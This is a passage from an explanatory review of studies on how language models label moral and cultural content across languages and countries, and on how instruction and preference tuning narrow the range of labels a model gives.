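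There is also no single Chinese reading to recover. *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with three Chinese ethnic groups* reports a survey of 761 Han, Uygur and Tibetan people, whose foundation scores differed significantly by ethnic group. Cheng and Hale recommend demographically representative annotators for future datasets. Texts from social media would also be less official, and *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, provides 25,671 Chinese comments for research on moral foundations.

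### Tuning on local labels

As a remedy, Cheng and Hale tried training on up to 1,000 labelled Chinese news sentences, added 50 at a time. Llama's scores fell at first, and those for care, fairness and sanctity did not recover. This may be partly because each batch contained ten sentences per foundation, although care is twelve times as common as sanctity in the news collection. The model may therefore have learned to use the "care" label too rarely.

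XLM-T eventually benefited from local labels but needed many more of them. Its fairness score first fell from 0.50 to 0.46 and began to improve only after about 1,100 sentences. On average, the classifiers needed about 1,600 sentences to reach 0.70 and 4,900 to reach 0.80.

Tuning on English labels can also make a model's results worse. Cheng and Hale repeated the Llama experiment on 492 Italian tweets about immigration, which native speakers had labelled. With English prompts, the loyalty score fell from 0.57 to 0.25 after tuning on English texts, and to 0.04 after tuning on English texts and Italian translations. They suggest that English-centred training can worsen a model's cultural bias, and that Italian ideas of sanctity owe much to Catholicism. But with Italian prompts, the same two rounds of tuning raised the loyalty score from 0.35 to 0.42 and then to 0.64, so cultural bias in the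 training labels can't be the whole explanation.

Prompt language also affected the Chinese results. The untuned 8B model scored higher on the news sentences with English prompts (0.53 against 0.42), while the 70B model scored higher with Chinese ones (0.60 against 0.51). Li and colleagues found a similar effect in nine models' moral judgments of Reddit posters. Changing the language of the written reasoning shifted the share judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5.

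Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the version that Cheng and Hale tuned is very small by the standards of late 2026. Current models probably interpret far more slang and political euphemism correctly. It is less clear that they would label filial piety differently, because that error does not seem to come from misinterpreting the text. Size alone did not help within the Llama family, where the untuned 70B model scored 0.18 on authority in both prompt languages, no better than chance.

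## Story morals and survey answers across countries

Cheng and Hale tested models in one language and scored each label as right or wrong. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared 14 languages and did not treat any answer as correct. They asked people and models for the moral of a story, the general lesson it conveys, and measured how much the answers varied. Morals from the two strongest models were slightly closer to a typical person's moral than another person's was, but the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did.

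Most other comparisons across many countries use questionnaires, and they often find that models' answers resemble those of Western populations. These findings are weaker evidence about annotation, because answering a questionnaire doesn't involve labelling a text.

### Fourteen stories in 14 languages

The stories are Wikipedia plot summaries of novels, one from each of 14 countries, including Egypt, Japan, Brazil and Hungary. Wu and Piper machine-translated each summary into the other 13 languages, which made 196 passages. For each passage, three people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, each wrote a moral, which made 588 morals. Each annotator was fluent in the passage's language and lived in the matching region.

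Seven models wrote one moral per passage. The prompt told them to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the relevant country, a form of sociodemographic prompting.

To compare two morals, Wu and Piper used embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is:

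cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The measure is fairly crude. "One must make sacrifices for others" and "Those who make sacrifices have obligations" scored 0.88, although sacrifice is a duty in the first and leads to duties in the second.

| Author of the morals | Similarity to people's morals in the same language | Similarity between morals in different languages |
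|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Phi3 (3.8B) | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Gemma3 (4B) | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Aya (8B) | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Aya (35B) | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The morals written for a Dutch crime novel illustrate the last column. Wu and Piper counted the word "justice" in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and in seven of Gemini's. The human morals they print for the same story include "Even experienced detectives can make mistakes" from Japan and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy" from Korea.

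The figures only weakly support Wu and Piper's suggestion that the larger models approximate the centre of human answers. If the morals in a set have an average similarity of c to one another, a vector at their exact centre has a similarity of about √c to each of them. For people writing in the same language, c is 0.43, so the centre would score about 0.65. GPT-4o and Gemini reach 0.47, which is much closer to an ordinary person's 0.43 than to 0.65, although perhaps no real sentence could reach 0.65.

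### Missing cultures or missing individuals

People who shared a language were barely more alike in their morals (0.43) than people who did not (0.42), so nearly all the variety in the human morals comes from individuals. The models clearly lack this variety between people, but the last column does not show that they erase cultural differences.

Testing for a lack of cultural variety would require several morals from the same model in the same language. Suppose GPT-4o wrote ten Polish morals for one story, with an average similarity of 0.80. Similarity would then be 0.12 lower between languages than within one, compared with 0.01 lower for people, so language would make more difference to GPT-4o's morals than to people's. One moral per passage is not enough to tell whether this is the case.

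The prompt may also have made the models' morals more uniform. Wu and Piper told the models to reflect values that were "important and widely accepted" in the culture, but asked people only for the story's central lesson. Preference tuning may contribute too. The human morals could appear too varied, because Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of them for looking AI-written. Restoring the originals did not change the direction of the results.

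In a follow-up survey, readers in the same 14 language groups made about 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. They slightly preferred morals written by people from their own culture to those written by people from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's to both. Judging model annotators by asking local people which output they like would therefore not reveal the missing variety.

### Values labelled by the models under test

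Wu and Piper then had GPT-4o and Gemini label the values the morals expressed, using ten categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each model labelled its own morals, the other model's and the people's. The table gives the percentage of morals that received each label.

| Value | GPT-4o labelling: people / GPT-4o / Gemini | Gemini labelling: people / GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 17 / 45 / 24 | 65 / 73 / 70 |
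| Self-direction | 16 / 43 / 33 | 42 / 65 / 62 |
| Benevolence | 13 / 33 / 27 | 29 / 41 / 39 |
| Achievement | 4 / 2 / 4 | 14 / 17 / 17 |
| Hedonism | 3 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 7 / 6 |
| Power | 3 / 2 / 1 | 7 / 2 / 3 |

Wu and Piper conclude that models over-represent widely shared values such as security and benevolence and under-represent rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. The labels from both model annotators support this conclusion for power and hedonism, but Gemini's labels suggest that models over-represent achievement.

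The size of the differences depends heavily on which model did the labelling. GPT-4o's morals express security more often than people's do, by 28 percentage points when GPT-4o does the labelling but only 8 when Gemini does. The two models agreed on 85.3% of the yes-or-no labels, but "yes" was so rare that, by the published percentages, an annotator that always answered "no" would have agreed with GPT-4o about 89% of the time.

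GPT-4o also found none of the ten values in 36% of the human morals, compared with 3% of the models' morals. Perhaps people often write morals that fit no category, or perhaps GPT-4o detects a value more easily when a sentence names it, as models' sentences tend to. The second explanation would be a labelling skew, and only human labels could distinguish between the two explanations. Wu and Piper did not collect human labels for the values, and they warn against treating the models' labels as ground truth.

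The study suggests that a model annotating the same text in different languages will label it more uniformly than readers would in the countries where those languages are spoken. It gives no reason to expect the labels to match any particular country's readers.

### From questionnaires to labels

A questionnaire measures which values someone endorses, but a person who cares little about purity may still recognize an appeal to it in a sermon and label it correctly. People's values and labels are more closely linked for offensiveness, since Davani's team found that raters' moral values shaped their ratings.

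The Arab and Indian majorities called the comment that lists same-sex marriage alongside theft offensive. The Western European majority did not, although Western Europeans are more accepting of homosexuality than people in most other regions and might be expected to object most. This one case suggests that a region's survey answers cannot simply be used to predict how its people will label a comment.

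*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) argues that a model can give culturally fitting answers to direct questionnaires without acting on them when it gives advice. The same could happen when it labels texts.

### Estimating the average Nigerian

For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Aliah Zewail and three other psychologists asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on moral foundations, then compared the estimates with real people's answers. The models overestimated people's concern for some values, especially care, and underestimated it for others, especially purity. GPT models overestimated the overall moral concerns of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in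 countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes the method. The human answers came from 90,802 people, and the team adjusted them to match each country's age and sex distribution. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, answered each question ten times per country on the same five-point scale. To measure the overall error for a country, the team took the Euclidean distance between the model's averages and the human ones on six foundations:

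distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

Here d₁ is the error on the first foundation, d₂ the error on the second, and so on. The distance was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Squaring removes the signs of the errors, so a large distance alone does not show that a model underestimated a country. The evidence of underestimation comes from the separate comparison of levels.

The team also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in the same languages, but the underestimates remained. The team found a similar pattern with a second questionnaire, which covers 63 countries and treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation.

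Part of the gap may come from how people use rating scales. If Nigerians choose "describes me extremely well" more readily than Canadians with the same convictions, a model that estimated those convictions correctly would still predict lower ratings than Nigerians gave. The participants also answered online, so they may be better educated and more globally connected than others in their countries.

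Other studies show a less simple geographic pattern. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six open models with personas from 19 cultural contexts. The models did worst on Japan, while one version of Qwen came close to the South African answers. Newer models may also know more about countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two others on ten survey indicators for 40 countries. The models placed countries accurately but were unreliable at tracking how they changed over time.

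These results apply most directly to sociodemographic prompting. For instance, a model told to label texts as a Nigerian reader might choose "purity" too rarely. The results provide little evidence about the labels a model gives without a profile. The error may also run in a different direction for other tasks or groups, since Occhipinti's instruct models exaggerated how much more offensive Black Americans would find a comment than White Americans would.

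### Asking in the local language

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether translating the prompt, without naming a country, is enough to get local values from GPT-4o mini. They used 13 questions from two long-running international surveys, each asking whether an action such as bribery, abortion or suicide is ever justifiable. They asked each question in the languages used for the survey in each country. The model answered ten times per question and language, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

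The answers changed considerably with the language, but the changes did not make them match national differences. The answers were closest to the public's in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are.

The pattern varied by topic:

- **Bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging:** the model condemned these almost everywhere, more strongly than the public did.
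- **Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex:** its answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries.
- **Political violence:** its answers varied more between countries than the public's, and were generally more permissive.

Vicario and colleagues also describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the West on the second group of topics. Western publics are more accepting, so this is hard to reconcile with the model's answers falling in the Western range, and the clustering is the safer finding to rely on.

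The study's design explains some of the lost national variety. The surveys used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, so the model's answers are the same for all seven. The same applies to a dozen Spanish-speaking countries. Shared languages cannot explain why answers for Western and non-Western countries became more similar, since most of those pairs use different languages.

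A company that translates its codebook into Arabic should expect some labels to change, as they did with Chinese prompts, but it has no reason to assume they will move closer to the labels Arab readers would give. The study does not show which labels would change, because the model judged named actions, not passages of text.

### Swedes, Bulgarians and their neighbours

National averages hide disagreement within each country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, so this is much better evidence about current systems. Each model answered 47 questions 20 times in English, and the team kept its most common answer to each. The team excluded eight questions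 because at least one model never answered them.

For each question, the alignment score was:

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 2 and a model answers 4 on a five-point question, A is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging A over the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model.

Country made the largest difference. Averaged over the models, Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians, which is about 0.45 of a point on a five-point question. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, or about a quarter of a point. People living comfortably on their income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it very difficult to get by. More educated respondents also scored higher, while men and women differed by less than 0.01.

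The team then tested how well a person's background predicted their alignment score. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model. Country together with 15 personal characteristics, such as education and religion, explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation was between people who shared the same country and characteristics. Adjusting the data to give every country the same demographic make-up hardly changed the gaps between countries.

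Those percentages look far larger than the under 2% that Schäfer's team found for offensiveness and politeness labels, probably mainly because each score here averages dozens of answers and so contains less noise. The gaps themselves are similar in size. The gap between Protestants and Muslims is a quarter of a point, while GPT-4o's offensiveness labels were 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings.

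The overall scores are a poor guide to which model represents Europeans best. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.745, but it tended to choose the midpoint, which is never very far from anyone's answer. This tendency favours groups whose members give moderate answers, although Wightman and colleagues found that extreme answering did not explain their main results.

They suspect that questions about gay rights and gender equality explain part of the religious gap. If so, a model annotator would probably match devout readers less well on texts about those subjects, even within one country. The gap would predict little about labels for loyalty or fairness.

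Giving a model a respondent's background does not necessarily close such gaps. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested this on two small open models with the same survey. The models' answers barely correlated with individual differences within a country, although the pooled data were sufficient to detect a correlation as low as 0.02.

### Ten questions in English

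Much of the evidence for a Western position comes from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Researchers place a model on the map by asking it ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, national pride, God, abortion and homosexuality.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated this with 12 models, using 30 differently worded prompts. All ten models they could place landed in the self-expressive half, where Western countries cluster. But changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries are from each other.

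For each model and question, they also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term is the standard deviation of a model's answers when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, and the second is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning noise was larger than the differences between models in those cases.

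This noise is a serious problem for ranking models by culture, but it does not undermine the finding that they share a Western position. Suppose the models' average answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable all fall between 8 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the noise is 0.6. The noise is then 1.5 times the spread between models, so the question cannot reliably tell the models apart, but it can still distinguish all of them from a country that averages 2.

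Nguyen and Ahmad go further and argue that the Western result may reflect the English ten-question instrument more than the models' training data. They point out that Chinese-developed models also land in the self-expressive half. However, those models may have learned from a lot of English text, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports in its subtitle that U.S. values persist in Chinese models. Studies using other instruments also find a Western lean, including those by Vicario's team and Zewail's team, which both used local languages. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) found that 20 models were closer to Western than to non-Western regions on 19 survey topics. The evidence therefore supports a general Western lean fairly well, but not a particular model's coordinates.

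Story morals and survey answers tell us little about how a model labels text unless the text concerns the same subjects as the questions. GPT-4o always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, so it might well be more likely than many religious readers to label condemnation of it offensive. Even this kind of guess is unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because 25 of 29 rewordings of the question changed its answer.

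Refusals to answer survey questions probably carry over more directly to labeling. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, declined to answer about national pride. Researchers who use such models as annotators should check for missing labels on texts about those subjects before comparing the labels they have.

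## How preference tuning narrows the labels a model gives

In Wu and Piper's study, story morals varied far less between languages when models wrote them than when people did. Preference tuning is one suspected cause. This is plausible because, if 70% of readers prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, a model fully tuned with the standard method can end up almost never giving the second answer.

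Released models concentrate their labels much more than base models do. It is less clear how much of this comes from preference tuning, because instruction tuning comes first and also narrows some answers. Base models' labels are also often too spread out, so part of the narrowing is an improvement.

### Wrong place or too little spread

A model's label distribution can be in the wrong place (a skew), have too little spread, or both. In the invented example below, people and two models rate one comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive).

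| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Skewed model | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Narrowed model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The skewed model's answers vary as much as people's do, but they are one step too lenient. The narrowed model never gives the ratings that half of the people chose, but its average and majority label are right, so a study that compared only those would find nothing wrong. The similarity score that Occhipinti's team used penalizes the narrowed model only mildly, giving it 0.875 and the skewed model 0.75.

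Narrowing and skew are harder to separate when the label is yes or no. A model that turns a 70 to 30 split into 99 to 1 has also moved towards the larger side. If the 30% are mostly devout readers, narrowing removes most of their interpretation from the data and so skews the labels against them.

### Entropy before and after tuning

Researchers can measure spread with normalised entropy, which takes the entropy H that Brown's team used to measure disagreement, applies it to a model's probabilities and divides it by its largest possible value:

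normalised entropy = H / log K

K is the number of labels. The result is 0 if one label has all the probability and 1 if all labels are equally probable.

The matched base and instruct models in the study of 23 open models give the clearest comparison. On the same offensiveness, politeness and intimacy ratings, Occhipinti and colleagues report an average normalized entropy of 0.919 for base models and 0.274 for instruct models. With five options, a model scores about 0.92 if it puts 42% on one option and 14.5% on each of the others, and about 0.27 if it puts 84% on one option and 16% on another.

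The base models' spread reflected human disagreement poorly. When the prompt contained no profile, instruct models' ratings were 0.077 closer to annotators' ratings on the team's scale from 0 to 1. When a base model gives 14.5% probability to "not offensive at all" for a vicious slur, it is failing to distinguish the slur from milder comments, not representing a minority of tolerant readers. Reducing that kind of entropy improves the labels.

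To tell whether tuning narrowed a model's labels too much, we would need to know the entropy of human labels on the same texts. These datasets have about six ratings per text, and six raters will often include no one who holds an opinion shared by one reader in ten.

Moral foundations labels show the same concentration. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models on four datasets, including Trager's Reddit corpus. The probability of the top label moved towards 100% after tuning and also as the models got larger, so size seems to narrow labels too. These figures overstate the problem a little, because a comment can express several foundations and the models wrote them one at a time. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "care" for the first label may still write "authority" next.

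### From a 70 to 30 preference to near unanimity

The most common form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that this procedure favours majorities even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. In their example, the public prefers apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model expresses that preference as 90% to 10%.

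The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings. It assumes that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the share of people who prefer A by the share who prefer B gives the odds, exp(r_A − r_B). The gap between the rewards, r_A − r_B, is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If 70% of people prefer the answer "offensive" for some comment and 30% prefer "not offensive", the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

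If the developer simply maximized the expected reward, the model would always give the answer with the higher score. Even a 51 to 49 preference would then become 100 to 0. RLHF limits this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If q is the tuned model's probability of "offensive" and q₀ is the starting model's, training maximizes:

q × r_A + (1 − q) × r_B − β × [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

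The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The developer chooses β, and a small β makes the penalty weak. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives:

tuned odds = starting odds × exp(gap / β)

The formula multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a label by people's odds of preferring it raised to the power 1/β. If 70% of people prefer "offensive" and the starting model already gave that label 70% of the time, both odds are 7/3, and the tuned odds are (7/3) to the power 1 + 1/β. The table gives the share left for "not offensive", the label that the other 30% of people prefer, from three starting points.

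| β | Start: 70% "offensive" | Start: 50% | Start: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 2,000 |

When β is large, the result depends heavily on the starting model and sometimes happens to match the human split, but when β is small, the minority answer nearly disappears regardless of the starting model. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same general family does not remove the bias.

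The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the 70 to 30 split exactly, that training reaches its optimum, and that the comparisons include this question or ones similar enough for the scores to carry over. Stopping training early would leave a larger share of minority answers. People who compare chatbot answers rarely choose between two labels for an offensive comment, so the table shows the method's target and does not predict any particular model's labels.

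It often makes sense for a chatbot to concentrate on the majority answer. If 70% of readers prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, a model that always gives the majority answer satisfies 70% of them, while one that picks at random in a 70 to 30 ratio satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But a model tuned to give the most welcome answer can mislead researchers who treat its probabilities as an estimate of how many people would give each answer.

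### A liking for familiar text

Xiao's account needs people to prefer one answer to the other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that collapse can happen even when they have no such preference, because annotators favour text that is familiar and easy to read. They model the reward as:

reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability)

A model trained only to predict text gives familiar wording a high probability, so the second term stands for familiarity. Putting this reward into the RLHF formula gives:

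tuned odds = (starting odds)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality gap / β)

If α is above zero, tuning exaggerates whatever the starting model already favoured, even between answers of equal quality.

To estimate α, the team compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts that annotators had rated equally correct. The more predictable answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure familiarity and 0.65 with another. If α is 0.57, tuning with a β of 1 would move two equally good answers from probabilities of 70% and 30% to 79% and 21%. With a β of 0.1, the second answer's probability would fall to about 1 in 290.

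Part of α probably reflects real quality, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing tends to be more predictable. The estimate also comes from whole chatbot answers, with familiarity averaged over all their words. "Offensive" and "not offensive" hardly differ in style, so a preference for smooth prose should affect these labels less than a joke or the moral of a story. For labels, Xiao's mechanism seems more important, though both could operate.

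### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Preference tuning is the cause in both accounts, but comparing base with instruct models cannot test them, because most instruct models have also been through instruction tuning. Comparing models released at several stages of training is a better test. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, used four such sets of OLMo models to study which countries come up when a model can pick any place.

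Researchers wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and told each model to choose which place to answer about. In a separate test of eight commercial and open models in 24 languages, most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. Among the remaining answers, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and the two countries tied for first in the eighth model's answers.

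The table gives the normalised entropy of the countries that each OLMo model named in English.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Entropy fell during instruction tuning, when references to Japan and the United States rose sharply. Later training changed it only slightly, and raised it in three of the four cases. So preference tuning did not cause most of the narrowing, at least on this task.

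Entropy also fell from the base to the instruct version in seven of the eight other models. In Gemma-2-9B it rose from 0.70 to 0.71, although the paper's text describes the fall as universal. Most instruct models named more countries than their base versions (Llama 3.1 8B went from 109 to 174) but spread their answers less evenly.

Entropy is often normalised by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of countries each model named. If the team did this, a longer list of countries could by itself lower the normalised entropy. Without that division, entropy would rise rather than fall for Gemma-2-27B, but it would still fall at instruction tuning in all four OLMo rows.

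Choosing a country to talk about is very different from labelling a comment, and the base models had to complete a sentence while the other models answered a question. Other evidence on which training stage reduces diversity is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study in which some model families lost most of their diversity during instruction tuning and others during preference tuning. It also cites a study in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to instructions.

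Instruction tuning has no reward to exaggerate, so any narrowing it causes has to come from somewhere else, most likely its examples. It trains the model to give a high probability to the answers in those examples. If 70% of the examples for a comment say "offensive", the average loss is:

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, so training on individual people's labels pulls the model towards the human split. If the developer has kept only the majority label, every example is labelled "offensive" and the loss is lowest at q = 1. The same method can therefore narrow or widen the range of labels a model gives, depending on whether its examples include the dissenting answers. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) makes the related argument that cultural variety is lost because cultural content shrinks in the later stages of training, where the data concentrate on reasoning and alignment.

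### Why a higher temperature does not restore the missing readings

The simplest way to get more varied labels is to raise the model's temperature setting, which flattens its probabilities before it picks an answer. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and at a very high T every option becomes about equally likely.

Setting T to 11 would restore the human split exactly if the starting model matched that split on every comment and tuning raised the odds to the eleventh power, as in the first column above with β at 0.1. Real models are unlikely to meet both conditions, and temperature cannot change the order of the options.

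An invented sentence describes Chen, who moves home to care for his father and asks his father's permission before large purchases. Half of the annotators might label it "authority" while a tuned model puts 96% of its probability on "care".

| | Care | Authority | Loyalty | Fairness | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Model, T = 1 | 96% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
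| Model, T = 3 | 54% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 9% |
| Model, T = 10 | 29% | 17% | 18% | 19% | 17% |

At T = 10 the labels are more varied than the annotators' own, but "authority" is still tied for last, and its share cannot exceed 20% at any temperature. Most of the added variety comes from labels that hardly any annotator chose, so the higher entropy does not mean the skew is gone.

The order of a tuned model's less likely labels seems unreliable. Ma and colleagues found that when Llama 3 gave a tweet a second emotion label, 48% to 69% of the time it was not the label with the second-highest probability at the first step. For Reddit comments, the figure was 22% to 50%. On the moral foundations corpus, the base models' second-highest probability was a better guide to whether another label would follow.

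Ma's team also measured how far Llama 3 70B Instruct was from the annotators on that corpus by adding up the differences in the share choosing each of the six foundations. Confidences derived from the first step's probabilities were off by a total of 1.85, while treating each label the model wrote as certain was off by 1.07. A simple classifier that read the model's activations was off by 0.44. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that classifier had learned from human labels, but it suggests that the activations contain usable information about other readings that is missing from the probabilities, which are all that temperature adjusts.

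Temperature also spreads disagreement randomly across comments. Of the ten readers, the three religious conservatives always rejected the label "offensive". A model could match the group's 70 to 30 split on each of the 100 comments, but if it labelled the whole set ten times, each run would reject the label for about 30 comments picked by chance. No run would resemble the labels given by the conservatives or by the other seven readers.

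### Asking for the whole distribution

Zhang's team proposes asking a model for several responses with their probabilities instead of one response. A model asked for a joke about coffee tends to repeat its most likely joke, but if the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely response is a varied list. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and that diversity increased more in more capable models.

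The probabilities may contribute little to this. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for a plain list of answers and found it no better. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, a plain list covered 90% of the possible answers and a list with probabilities covered 84%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 89% and 90%.

Annotation is a different problem, since the codebook already lists the possible labels and the model only has to estimate how many people would choose each. The closest test is *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, by Ni, Fan and colleagues. They had models estimate what share of annotators would call a post hate speech, find a given type of emotion in a comment, or prefer one chatbot answer to another. Stated percentages had the greatest advantage over repeated sampling on texts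 where people were deeply divided. On those texts, the stated percentages were closer to the human split in 98% of the matched comparisons.

Ni's team also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models, tuned on human feedback, with DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it. DeepSeek trained R1 with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. It then trained the smaller models to imitate R1's written answers. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and each chat model was built on the same base model as the one it was compared with.

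The table gives the average error on divided texts, where between a third and a half of the annotators rejected the majority label. An error of 0.20 means a model's estimate was off by 20 percentage points. The prompts contained no examples.

| Label | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | R1 and derived models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
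| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Telling the chat models to reason step by step brought them closer to the human split on all five tasks. But R1 and the models derived from it beat the chat models in only 18% of the matched comparisons on texts that people labeled differently. Ni and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards makes models worse at predicting disagreement where disagreement is high.

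The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Only R1 had that training, and the other four models learned from its answers. On average, the five models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but better on four of the five tasks than chat models that answered immediately. They seem to benefit less from reasoning than the chat models do, and forcing them to reason longer rarely helped. On randomly chosen texts, where people mostly agree, their percentages were closer to people's than the chat models' were in 62% of comparisons.

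Ni's team read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's reasoning considered people from different backgrounds. The team suspects that training on problems with one correct answer encourages R1's approach. R1 dates from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

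None of these methods did well. On every divided text, between one third and two thirds of the annotators had said yes, so answering "50%" every time would never have been off by more than 17 points. All 15 average errors in the table are larger than that. Always answering "50%" would be useless for picking out the divided texts in a larger set, but the comparison shows how far the models underestimated disagreement, or mistook its direction, even when explicitly prompted to consider it.

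Larger models predicted majority labels better in 87% of the settings, but their estimates for divided texts were better in only 57%.

### Training on individual answers

The other remedy is to train the model on the answers of many individuals, including the dissenters. Skobelev and colleagues tried this with four small instruct models and three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Each prompt named a demographic group and a survey question. To measure diversity they used the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

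C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

For a 70 to 30 split, C is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The ratio R is the model's C divided by the human C. If R is above 1, the model's answers are too uniform, and if it is below 1, they are too varied.

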